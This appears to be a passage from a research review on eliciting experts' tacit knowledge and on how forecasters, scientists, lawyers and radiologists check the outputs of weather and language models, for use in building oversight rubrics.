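If an interviewer asks her a week later why she rejected the summary and she says the same thing, she is naming a cause, and Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply. Perhaps she first felt that the summary did not fit a patient who was well enough to go home, looked for the reason, and found the unit. Perhaps an error in the previous summary had already made her suspicious. In either case she would naturally mention the unit, and a colleague who had never seen the summary would probably mention it too. The same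 doubts apply to the reasons experts give in CDM interviews.

Doubt about the doctor's account may not matter much for this error. A glucose value in the wrong unit is wrong however she noticed it, so "Every laboratory value has the correct unit" is a sound rubric item even if her account is inaccurate. The doubt matters more when the reported cue is not itself an error. Suppose she had said that the summary sounded too confident. That cue would belong in a rubric only if the confident wording had led her to the mistake. Otherwise, the item might only add false alarms.

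### Whether the knowledge helps other people

An expert's account can be incomplete and partly mistaken and still be useful for teaching. The best-known example comes from poultry farming. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when they look almost the same. Experts examine the cloaca, the opening under the tail, and can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The skill is reputed to take years to learn and to be nearly impossible to explain.

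Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, asked people with no experience to judge the sex of chicks from 18 pictures of the cloacal region. These novices did slightly better than chance. The researchers then gave them brief instructions on where to find one small structure and how to judge its shape, which tends to be convex in males and flat or concave in females. When the novices judged the same pictures again in a different order, they did about as well as a sample of experts. The correlation between the two groups' answers on individual pictures also rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This makes it more likely that the instructions captured something the experts themselves rely on, rather than just another way to get the right answer.

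So a skill that seems impossible to put into words may depend on a cue that can be described in a sentence or two, once somebody has worked out what it is. But the novices judged pictures that already showed the right part of the chick, whereas a professional has to hold a live bird, expose the structure and judge it in about half a second. The set also included rare and difficult cases on which the experts scored well below their usual 98%, so matching them there is less impressive than matching them in a hatchery. The task was also well suited to a written rule, because it had only two possible answers and one feature went a long way towards separating them. By contrast, a person checking a discharge summary does not know in advance what kind of error to look for, or whether there is one.

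Courses based on CTA try to teach longer and more varied tasks. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons about the cricothyrotomy and turned the results into a lesson script, slides and a practice aid. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to this course or the usual one. Five surgeons who did not know which course each person had taken then watched them perform the procedure on a model. The CTA group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a large difference of about one standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the actions and decisions involved.

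The scoring somewhat favoured the CTA group. The 19-point checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson, and the CTA group had practised with an aid based on it. Their instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed, while the control group's instructor had not seen the CTA materials. The result shows that people can learn what a CTA contains, but it is weaker evidence that they improved at the procedure in ways the checklist does not cover.

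Other studies have had similar success. In a 2018 trial of 22 medical students, summarised in OrthoEvidence's *Cognitive Task Analysis improves understanding of femoral IM nailing*, a CTA-based teaching tool improved understanding of how to repair a broken thigh bone with a metal rod more than standard training did. The broadest evidence comes from Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's (2013) meta-analysis, *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, which found that CTA-based courses had an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trainee on such a course would outperform about 81% of the comparison group. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee (2004) had found an advantage about twice as large, at 1.72 standard deviations. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon also found that the benefit varied substantially with the type of CTA and the setting, so the benefit to any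 one project could differ considerably from the average.

The CTA studies record transfer to people, but they cannot show that the experts' hidden knowledge was what transferred. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that the earlier studies changed two things at once. The CTA-based courses had different content, and they also presented it differently, since someone who has just broken a task into steps and decisions tends to design a lesson around them. Learners might have gained nearly as much if a good teacher had reorganised the ordinary material in the same way.

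### Which kinds of tacit knowledge could be written down

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), by the sociologist Harry Collins, offers a way to sort these results. It divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from stating it.

| Kind | Why people do not state it | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody asked, the expert is keeping it secret, or the expert does not realise that others need it | A step that a surgeon skips when teaching | Yes, with enough effort |
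| Somatic | The body and brain do the work without using rules that a person could follow | Balancing on a bicycle | Scientists could describe it, but reading the description would not give anyone the skill |
| Collective | It belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in that community | Riding a bicycle in traffic, where each country has its own habits | Only in part, and the description goes out of date |

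Collins based the first kind partly on his research on physicists trying to build a new type of laser in the 1970s. Nobody he studied built one from published articles alone, partly because the articles left out details that their authors had not thought to include or did not know were important. Those who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

Most of the omissions in the surgical studies look relational, since the surgeons supplied the missing steps when asked. Knowledge of the shape that separates male from female chicks was also relational, because a short instruction could convey it, while the handling of the bird is somatic. The "look of the baby" in Militello's framework for newborn-care nurses is harder to classify. Some of it may be a few describable signs, as with the chick sexers' skill, and some may be visual recognition that no list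 of signs could teach. A machine might still learn the second part. Somatic knowledge is hard to teach in writing because people cannot use the instructions, but a model that learns from thousands of labelled photographs does not need them.

Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind to capture. A radiologist knows how much doubt "cannot exclude" conveys to the doctors at a particular hospital, and may sense that an AI-written report uses the phrase wrongly. A rubric could record that convention, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, and the radiologist would probably not think of most such conventions until a report broke one. Collins doubted that machines could acquire this kind of knowledge at all, but he was writing before language models learned from enormous amounts of human text. That training has clearly given them a good deal of it, though much less of what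 a single hospital has never written down.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

All of this assumes that the expert's doubt is worth recording. Klein had spent his career documenting intuitions that turned out to be right, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented ones that turned out to be wrong, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters meet these conditions reasonably well, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when they have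 had no chance to learn the cues.

Experts checking a model's output rely on two kinds of regularity. The first comes from their own field. Apixaban, for example, has the same starting dose for a new clot whether a doctor or a language model writes the summary, and a pharmacist who has seen hundreds of such patients has had plenty of chances to learn it. The second comes from the model, which tends to make certain errors, accompanied by certain signs. A pharmacist might learn over several months that one system's mistakes cluster in summaries of long hospital stays. When the supplier replaces the model, that pattern may disappear or even reverse, but the new summaries won't show her the change, and she will feel as sure as before about which ones to read closely.

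Feedback is the weaker condition for both. The pharmacist may never hear about a wrong dose she approved. She gets even less feedback about her false alarms if she corrects the draft herself and nobody reviews the correction. Years of checking AI drafts would then increase her confidence more than her skill.

Kahneman and Klein also observe that professionals are often expert at only some parts of their job and don't know which parts those are. An interviewer collecting cues for an oversight tool should therefore treat the pharmacist's two sorts of knowledge differently. Her statements about doses are likely to be right and to stay right. Her impressions of how the model goes wrong are guesses until someone checks them against outputs with known errors, and that check will need repeating whenever the model changes.

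## Observation of experts checking model outputs

Weather forecasters come closer than most professionals to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for judging a model. They read output from the same few models every day and soon see from the weather which runs were wrong. They have been doing this for decades, mostly with models that use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its measured state.

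### How forecasters judge a model run

A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a particular day. According to *It was only a guess…* (1986), a US National Weather Service note, forecasters who depend on models need to be able to judge when and how a run is going wrong. One way is to compare the run with current observations. Every run starts from the model's estimate of the current atmosphere, so if that estimate puts a storm in the wrong place, the forecaster has good reason to doubt the rest of the run.

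*The MURI Uncertainty Monitor (MUM)*, by Jones and Joslyn, describes how four US Navy forecasters checked the output of weather models in the early 2000s. The forecasters thought aloud while they wrote airport forecasts at a base in Washington State, and the researchers recorded their voices and screens. The forecasters spent more time checking the models' starting estimates than on anything else. All four tried to judge how far to trust the models, mostly by mentally comparing the output with other information. They also talked about the models' biases and how they would adjust for them.

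Forecasters can also spot a bad run by knowing a model's recurring errors. Estupiñán, the science and operations officer at a National Weather Service office in Texas, gives examples in an online lesson for forecasters. When a strong low-level wind blows from the west over the Appalachians, the air warms as it descends on the eastern side. The models underestimate this warming, so a forecaster can raise the predicted maximum temperature there. Other biases last only as long as a spell of weather. During a heatwave around Dallas in August 2010, a statistically corrected version of the main US model had predicted temperatures that were too high almost every time for five days. The heatwave looked likely to last, so Estupiñán advises either lowering the model's figures or forecasting the same temperatures again.

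Rules like these are easy to write down because each one specifies a situation and the direction of the error. Forecasters can pass them on at the change of shift. *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha's field study of forecasters, describes how the departing forecaster goes through the screen displays to justify his decisions to the incoming one.

It is harder to write down how forecasters form their own picture of the weather. In another of Estupiñán's examples, from January 2010, three models disagreed about where rain would fall in south Texas. Observations at the time showed unstable air and a sharp change in humidity across the area, which together favour thunderstorms. Models are often poor at predicting when and where thunderstorms will start, so a forecaster who saw that thunderstorms were likely knew where to distrust all three. Thunderstorms formed, and the rain was much heavier than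 the models had predicted.

Estupiñán also quotes a 2003 cognitive task analysis, by Klein's company, of forecasters who issue storm warnings. Their work often begins when they get up and look out of the window. Later, an expert looking at a line of storms can predict which part will speed up and where it will turn and cause damage. The analysts attribute this to a "fine set of cues". Like "look of the baby" in Militello's framework for nurses, that phrase is too vague to help a programmer much.

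Jones and Joslyn found that few of the Navy forecasters went through a stage of building a detailed picture of the current atmosphere. Most applied rules of thumb, such as forecasting strong southerly winds whenever a weather system was approaching the coast. They seldom compared models directly with each other and rarely checked how well the models had done in the past few days. In a follow-up study, forecasters rated the models each time they finished a forecast. They kept to the same routine even when the models were doing badly, although Jones and Joslyn had expected them to work differently.

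Jones and Joslyn suspect that the forecasters avoided whatever strained their memory most, because they were working to a deadline and people kept interrupting them. Four forecasters at one base are too few to show how common this is. In a Canadian experiment that Purcell describes, the meteorologist began each day by diagnosing the models' recent performance, so this check can be made part of the job.

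The Navy study led to a prototype tool that automated some of the skipped checks. It showed a green, yellow or red light for each model based on the model's recent errors. It also used an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different versions or starting points of a model, and showed a red light when those forecasts disagreed more than they had on eleven-twelfths of past occasions. The researchers had watched experts to find out what to automate, and much of what they chose was work the experts were not doing. They had not yet tested whether the lights improved forecasts.

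### What human correction adds

*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes how Canadian forecasters tested what happens when people have to form their own picture of the weather first. For two weeks in early 2001, three forecasters in Winnipeg started from the text of an automated forecast and had radar, satellite images and measurements from the ground and the upper air, but no other model data. Their forecasts beat the automated ones and were significantly better than the official forecasts from the same centre. A second test a few months later confirmed the result. More than a dozen further groups then took part in a one-week version, and all did at least slightly better than the official forecasts.

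Every Project Phoenix group forecast better than colleagues who had more information. McCarthy, who co-founded the project and is not a neutral judge of it, explains in his review of *Minding the Weather*, a book by Robert Hoffman and colleagues about how expert forecasters think, that forecasters had come to depend too heavily on the models. The Phoenix groups may also have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment, but it would be surprising if effort alone had put every group ahead. If McCarthy is right, a radiologist should look at a scan before reading an AI draft of the report, although this would use up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

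The best long-term figures on human correction come from the US Weather Prediction Center, where forecasters study several models and then draw their own rainfall maps. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), compared these maps with the models' forecasts using the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

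A hit here is a place where the forecast predicted heavy rain and heavy rain fell. The score falls when a forecaster misses rain or predicts too much of it, so a forecaster can't raise it just by forecasting rain everywhere. The hospital tool described earlier, with 80 hits, 20 misses and 90 false alarms, would score 0.42.

Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main US models at predicting an inch or more of rain in the next day. They scored 5% to 15% higher than the European model, which the study covered from 2008 to 2012. At the rate the main US global model was improving, it would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters' 2012 score. But in 2012 the forecasters did not score significantly higher than an automated forecast that combined several models and corrected for bias.

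The forecasters issued their maps three to seven hours after the individual models' output arrived, so they could use newer observations. The later timing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because their advantage over the main US global model was about as large for the third day ahead as for the first. Beyond 36 hours they relied almost entirely on their own blends of the models, so much of their skill must have been in knowing how much weight to give each one. The automated forecast did a similar job without anyone having to interview a forecaster.

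Large corrections were more clearly worthwhile. When forecasters changed a statistically corrected temperature forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they generally improved it a great deal. A small average advantage can therefore hide cases where a forecaster's doubt is very valuable, and designers of oversight tools should probably ask forecasters about those cases.

Some meteorologists have long worried that good models would make forecasters worse. According to *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts*, Snellman warned in 1977 of a "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters who only modified automated guidance or passed it on would start to follow it blindly and the recent gains in accuracy would disappear. Accuracy kept rising instead, but better models can raise the accuracy of official forecasts even while forecasters contribute less. At the Weather Prediction Center, forecasters'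 yearly scores had correlations of about 0.9 with those of the two US models.

### Learning the errors of AI weather models

AI weather models learn patterns from records of past weather rather than calculating the weather from physics. James Franklin, a former forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these patterns are too subtle for a person to extract unaided. Forecasters cannot assume that AI models have the same weaknesses as physics-based models. For instance, Estupiñán's rule about the Appalachians depends on how physics-based models mix the air near the ground, and an AI model might not make the same mistake.

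The Hurricane Center experimented with the new models during the 2025 season. Wallace Hogsett, its science operations officer, told the National Weather Service that staff and their partners tested the tools before using them for real decisions, and that the center began using them for guidance as forecasters gained experience.

The best model has since proved very hard to improve on. The Miami television station Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported Franklin's preliminary figures, which showed that forecasters would have had a lower average track error that season if they had issued the tracks from Google DeepMind's hurricane model unchanged. The model was again more accurate than the official forecasts in figures up to 6 September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

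CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of the Hurricane Center's review of the season, notes that the center's official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were better than the 2020–2024 average at every range. Slides from NOAA, its parent agency, show that the official track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa beat nearly all the models, which disagreed widely. DeepMind's forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. That could mean the forecasters recognised which models were wrong, or that they gave a lot of weight to DeepMind.

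Forecasters can't tell from average errors which of DeepMind's runs to doubt. They need experience of the model's failures, and an accurate model has few. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count only 13 tropical storms in the 2025 Atlantic season, five of which became hurricanes. Forecasters probably still know little about how the model tends to behave.

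### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Language models make a much wider range of errors than weather models, and there is no next-day outcome to check them against. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched scientists check a model's answers to questions about their own papers. The system searched the papers for up to 60 relevant sentences and passed them to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, with instructions to answer only from the papers and to cite them.

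The researchers began by building an error schema. Their team included three scientists with 15 to 40 years of experience, a developer of language models and a specialist in how people use computers. Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on each answer. These two and the developer then labelled the errors described in the comments. Of the 49 labels, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. The whole team sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories over three two-hour meetings.

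| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Gives differences of up to 16% where the paper has 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | Expands "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" when it means "Blade Vortex Interaction" |
| Incomplete answer | Lists the limits of a satellite method but leaves out the main one, the exponential growth in combinations |
| Question interpretation | Explains how a simulation was improved when the question was how its data were made comparable with real data |
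| Synthesis issue | Refers to "all three papers" when there are four |
| Formatting issue | Mentions points A and B without saying what they are |
| System failure | Claims the papers do not give a type of microphone architecture that one of them was written to explain |

One of their examples is an answer about testing a set of 185 microphones before it went into use. The answer correctly said that eight had needed replacing, but it left out the main early test, from which the engineers had learned most. The developer labelled this as missing information, and the scientist also labelled it as an error of chronology. Because the developer was labelling the scientist's comment, the example doesn't show whether the developer could have found the error alone. It shows only how two people described a known error, although Martin-Boyle and colleagues present the difference as something the developer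 missed.

Ten more scientists and engineers, all from NASA's Langley Research Center and with 10 to 45 years of experience, then tested the schema. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions: three about each paper and three that covered all of them. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and said aloud what they thought was wrong. They then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the schema. The checklist left out system failures, because recognising those takes knowledge of how language models work.

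| Error | Experts who raised it unprompted | Experts who raised it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Discusses papers separately without connecting them | 8 | 1 |
| Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answers a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
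| Fabricates citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new findings, since all ten experts raised misinterpretation unprompted and none raised it with the checklist. Without help, the experts were good at noticing when an answer got their work wrong or missed its point, but few noticed invented references, even though these are among the best-known errors of language models.

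The figure of eight for citations is doubtful. In the text, Martin-Boyle and colleagues name only five experts who found fabricated citation details with the checklist. It is also unclear how the one expert who found such errors unprompted did so. They write in one place that experts found these errors only by chance, as when one saw a mistake in their own name, but in another that one expert checked the citations deliberately. Even if the true figure is five, many more experts found the errors with the checklist than without it.

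The experts missed these errors despite checking carefully. All of them compared answers with their papers, especially numbers, tables and figures. Several also designed questions to expose mistakes. One wrote misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them, and another mixed easy parts with very hard ones. The researchers suggest that the experts neglected citations because they did not know that language models invent them, or because looking up references takes too long in a two-hour session. Either explanation would make this a different problem from the tacit knowledge in earlier sections, because the experts could easily have said how to check a reference but did not think to do it or did not have time.

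### What the experts' remarks reveal about their cues

One expert had written about a safety system that works only in a crash, and asked about the system's benefits during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The answer treated a crash as if it could be part of normal running. The expert objected that the two are mutually exclusive and that you need background knowledge to see this. The expert's cue was that the answer didn't begin by saying that the system does nothing in normal running, as a good answer would have.

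A rubric could deal with this error through a specific item or a general one. A specific item might be "The answer says that the system does not operate under nominal conditions". This contains the expert's knowledge, so almost any AI judge could apply it, but it would be useful for only one question. A general item might be "If the question assumes something impossible, the answer points this out". This would apply to thousands of questions, but the judge would have to know what is impossible in each case.

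Another expert asked, "What is a diffractive optic?" The model answered that it changes light "through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The expert pointed out that diffractive optics work by diffraction, as their name suggests, and that the answer listed other processes. The absence of "diffraction" is easy to see once someone has mentioned it, and a layperson could have used this cue. But a rule that definitions must repeat the key word in a name would cause false alarms. For example, it would reject a correct description of an aircraft's black box as orange.

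The same expert asked how diffractive optics are made and got an answer about their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong", the expert said, but it did not answer the question. A checker with very little knowledge of optics could catch this error by carefully comparing the answer with the question. Only one of the ten experts raised this kind of error unprompted, perhaps because it is easy to approve an answer full of true statements about one's own subject.

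Some of the signs that reassured the experts were unreliable. Most liked the model to admit what it did not know, and one called its refusal to guess at numbers in a figure "a very virtuous response". But the model told another expert that a paper gave no specific numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. The expert knew the table was there, but a reader who had never seen the paper might have taken the false admission for honesty.

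The experts also blamed themselves for some of the model's answers. One said an answer had taken an unexpected direction, "Maybe in part because of the way I asked it." That is fair when a question is ambiguous, but it could also lead an expert to excuse a wrong answer, which would then be missing from the error counts.

### How much the study can show

The study counts how many experts mentioned each kind of error at least once, so it doesn't provide a hit rate. An expert who noticed one misinterpretation out of 12 counts the same as one who noticed all 12. Each expert also saw different answers, so when nobody reported a kind of error, it may not have occurred. The study doesn't provide a false alarm rate either, and some complaints were matters of taste. For example, some experts wanted full technical detail, while others criticised the same level of detail as wordy.

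The experts had written both the papers and the questions, so they already knew what the papers said and what each question was supposed to mean. A scientist asking about somebody else's paper would probably miss many of the misinterpretations and omissions that these experts found. One expert raised this concern about omissions in particular, because only someone who has read a paper closely can tell that the model has ignored part of it.

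The researchers write only that the checklist "appeared to help". Every expert used it second, so they might have found some of the extra errors simply by going through the answers again. This is less plausible for errors in the citations, which they had mostly ignored until they reached the checklist's questions about them. But the experts found the 34 questions tiring, so they might have found more errors with a shorter list or a fresh start. The researchers could have settled much of this by having half of the experts review the answers a second time without the checklist.

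Mixtral is also small and old by current standards, and the study used it partly because it could run on local computers. A current model would be much less likely to define a diffractive optic without mentioning diffraction. If newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, the remaining errors may be the kinds experts miss, and the study would then overstate how well scientists notice errors unaided.

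All seven categories appeared again in the second group's unprompted comments, which the researchers take as support for the schema. They describe this as a fresh analysis, but they also say they applied the schema's labels wherever they fitted, so it was not an independent test. The second group also reported invented equations, false technical claims and false statements about the wider field, none of which were in the original schema. Two scientists' comments on 68 answers had therefore not produced a complete list, which is broadly consistent with the studies of surgeons.

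### Checking strategies in other professions

Lawyers have good reason to check citations, which most of the scientists ignored. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed an investigator and 16 current or former public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer. The interviewees thought a person should check any legal research done by AI. The researchers cite a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations in court by April 2026, involving 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Scientists get much less feedback from public embarrassment of this kind.

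However, the lawyers were describing what people should do, and 59% of them had not used AI in their work, whereas Martin-Boyle and colleagues watched what the scientists did. If interviewed beforehand, the scientists might well have said that references need checking too. Many attorneys have failed to check theirs, according to the tracker, which can only include fabricated citations that a court discovered.

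There is less evidence on other professions. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little research on how people check AI output in everyday settings. It describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which data analysts typically checked both the procedure behind an AI-generated analysis and the data. It also describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which people in office and other knowledge-based jobs reported checking the sources a model referred to, or independent ones. In Kelley and colleagues' own survey of 1,503 people in the US, about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing an answer with other material online.

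The clearest similarity among these groups is that they compare the output with something outside it. Forecasters use satellite pictures, scientists use their papers, analysts use the data, and lawyers would use the original cases. An AI judge given only a question and an answer can't do this, however good its list of cues. Forecasters also rely heavily on knowing how each model tends to behave. The scientists had begun to develop such knowledge, and several compared the system with commercial chatbots they had used, but none had worked with the system daily for years.

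The groups also seem to skip similar work. The Navy forecasters rarely reviewed the models' recent performance, the scientists rarely looked up references, and people in Lee and colleagues' survey said that lack of time limited how critically they could think. These checks are more tedious than difficult, and tedium does not affect a program. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think software could do some of the checking of citations, page numbers, mathematical symbols and false claims that information is missing. They expect missed main points, misunderstood questions and false technical explanations to be much harder to detect automatically, because finding them depends on understanding the field. They did not test either prediction, and a judge built on a newer model may have far more knowledge of optics or crash safety than Mixtral had.

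## Experiments with cues and planted errors

Nobody knew how many errors the NASA scientists missed when they read a model's answers about their own papers. A researcher who plants the errors, or who already knows which patients had cancer, can count the misses. Such experiments are usually less realistic, because people know they are taking a test and meet far more errors in an hour than they would in a normal day's work.

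### Tests of how well people use cues

Mark Wiggins, Thomas Loveday and their colleagues, psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney, measure how well people use cues without relying on people's explanations of their own judgements. They set short computer tasks that should be easier for people who have learned a field's cues. None of their studies described here was about AI errors. In *Identifying Diagnostic Experts*, Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues (2012) gave four such tasks to 50 children's intensive care staff with 3 to 26 years' experience in the field.

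| Task | What the person does | Sign of skilled cue use |
|---|---|---|
| Feature identification | Finds the abnormal reading on a patient's monitor, in one version after seeing it for 1.5 seconds | Fast and accurate answers |
| Paired association | Rates how closely two phrases are related after seeing them for 1.5 seconds | Ratings that vary widely |
| Feature discrimination | Chooses a treatment, then rates how useful nine kinds of information were | Ratings that vary widely |
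| Information acquisition | Opens screens of information about a vaguely described patient | Opening the screens out of their listed order |

Widely varying ratings count as a sign of expertise because an expert should find a few pieces of information vital and the rest useless, whereas a less skilled person may find everything moderately useful. But the score depends only on how much the ratings vary, so a doctor who was sure of the wrong cue would also score well.

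Loveday and colleagues used scores on the tasks to divide the staff into a group of 26 who did better and a group of 24 who did worse. The better group took about 30% less time to find the abnormal reading. The researchers call this group "genuine experts", but they had no separate measure of how well anyone diagnosed patients. More experienced staff scored only slightly better, with correlations of 0.33 at most, so the tasks at least measured something other than years in the job.

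Later studies compared the scores with separate measures of performance. In *The role of cue-based strategies in skilled diagnosis*, 54 histopathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, took a version of the tests and a separate diagnostic test. Those who used cues better also diagnosed more accurately, even after the researchers adjusted for how many cases each histopathologist reported in a year. According to *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, the link between the scores and performance at work is reasonably well established, though it is unclear how people maintain the skill.

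The link can be small, however. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020) asked 50 students to pick out phishing emails while steering trains in a simple simulation. Students with higher cue scores averaged 0.54 on the email task and the others 0.46, but it is unclear what these numbers mean. The researchers describe them as the number of phishing emails identified, divided by all the emails a student answered. Half of the emails were genuine, so by that definition even a perfect student would average only about 0.5. If the numbers are instead the share of all emails that students judged correctly, both groups scored close to chance.

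Nasser and colleagues also asked the students which part of an email had influenced them most: the sender's address, the subject line, the web link or the text. The answers did not differ significantly between students with high and low cue scores, or between those who were good and bad at the task, although the test scores had some connection with performance. This is only weak evidence against asking people for their cues, because the options were crude. A student who chose "the text" could have meant a spelling mistake or a threat to close an account.

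Someone building an oversight tool would probably find these tests more useful for deciding whom to interview than for discovering new cues. A hospital could use them to find the pharmacists who respond best to cues, who may not be the longest-serving. The tests could not uncover cues that nobody had mentioned before, because their content also comes from experts. Loveday and colleagues, for example, built theirs from interviews with two intensive care practitioners.

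### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes have a hunch that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is abnormal before they have found anything wrong. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested these hunches in four experiments, reported in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016). They showed experienced radiologists a mammogram for half a second, then replaced it with a white outline of the breast. The radiologists rated how sure they were that the patient was normal or needed to come back for more tests. When they had seen a whole breast, they also marked where they thought the abnormality was.

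The radiologists identified about 75% of abnormal mammograms, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016). To take account of false alarms as well, Evans and colleagues used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, however often a person says "abnormal". The last two columns of this table convert the results into the hit and false alarm rates of a radiologist equally good at recognising normal and abnormal images.

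| What the radiologist saw | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breast with a visible abnormality | 1.16 | 72% | 28% |
| The other breast of a patient with cancer, with no visible abnormality | 0.59 | 62% | 38% |
| A small patch of tissue without the abnormality, from either breast of such a patient | 0.33–0.40 | 57–58% | 42–43% |

The radiologists did no better than chance at marking the abnormality. The results in the second and third rows are even stranger, because the radiologists did better than guessing even though there was no visible abnormality to mark.

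Evans and colleagues tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to. The radiologists still did better than chance when the researchers paired breasts from different women or showed only one, so they were not relying only on a difference between the two breasts. Other radiologists' ratings of tissue density had almost no correlation with the hunches, so density did not seem to explain them either. Removing the fine detail from the images lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26, but removing the coarse structure made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the signal probably lies in fine texture spread throughout the tissue.

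Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists can detect a cancer without any idea where it is. A result no better than chance may only mean that an experiment was too small to find an effect. Evans and colleagues had also counted a click just outside the abnormality as completely wrong. Some apparent detections must have been lucky guesses, which would naturally come with the wrong location.

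Carrigan and colleagues showed 12 experienced readers 160 mammograms for either a quarter of a second or a full second. Half of the mammograms contained a single mass. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, readers who had correctly reported a mass after a quarter of a second clicked on it 11% of the time, compared with 4.4% expected by chance. In less dense breasts, they clicked on it about 35% of the time. Many of the other clicks landed close to the mass. For dense breasts, the researchers found that readers detected a mass without locating it no more often than lucky guessing would produce.

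This is good evidence that a radiologist can tell roughly where a mass is from a glance. It does not explain how radiologists could do better than guessing when a breast appears normal, a case Carrigan and colleagues did not test. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, suggest that there are probably two kinds of first impression, one from a particular spot and one from the whole image.

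If so, interviews are likely to work better for the first kind of hunch. A CDM interviewer who asks "What were you seeing?" invites the radiologist to describe a shape or a place. For the second kind, the answer may be "nothing in particular". A radiologist who is reluctant to say so could look at the image again, find a suspicious spot and sincerely report it as the reason. The spot might be cancer, which would make the mistaken explanation very convincing.

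These hunches are also much less accurate than a proper reading. In Gandomkar and colleagues' first experiment, 19 radiologists judged the same 60 cases after half a second and again under normal conditions. Their average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen case without cancer, was 0.77 after half a second and 0.90 under normal conditions. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Much of what radiologists know therefore comes from careful inspection, which they are more likely to be able to describe to an interviewer than a hunch.

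### Using a hunch without explaining it

A tool can use an expert's hunch even if the expert can't explain it. In their second experiment, Gandomkar and colleagues collected half-second ratings of 80 cases from 53 radiologists. They combined the average rating for each case with the score from a deep-learning program trained to detect breast cancer. The program alone had an AUC of 0.79 and the average rating alone had an AUC of 0.76, but together they reached 0.88. The margins of error overlap because only 20 of the cases were cancers.

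The improvement counts as transfer, but the program did not learn what the radiologists were responding to, so it would need new ratings for every new patient. A hospital also could not ask 53 radiologists to glance at each scan. When the program used only one radiologist's ratings, it improved for 34 of the 53 radiologists, and the average gain was only about 3%.

Individual hunches may add so little because they are inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, each time after a half-second view. Only 13 of them were consistent enough with their own earlier ratings to meet the minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor. A radiologist interviewed about a single hunch may therefore be describing a reaction they would not have had on another day.

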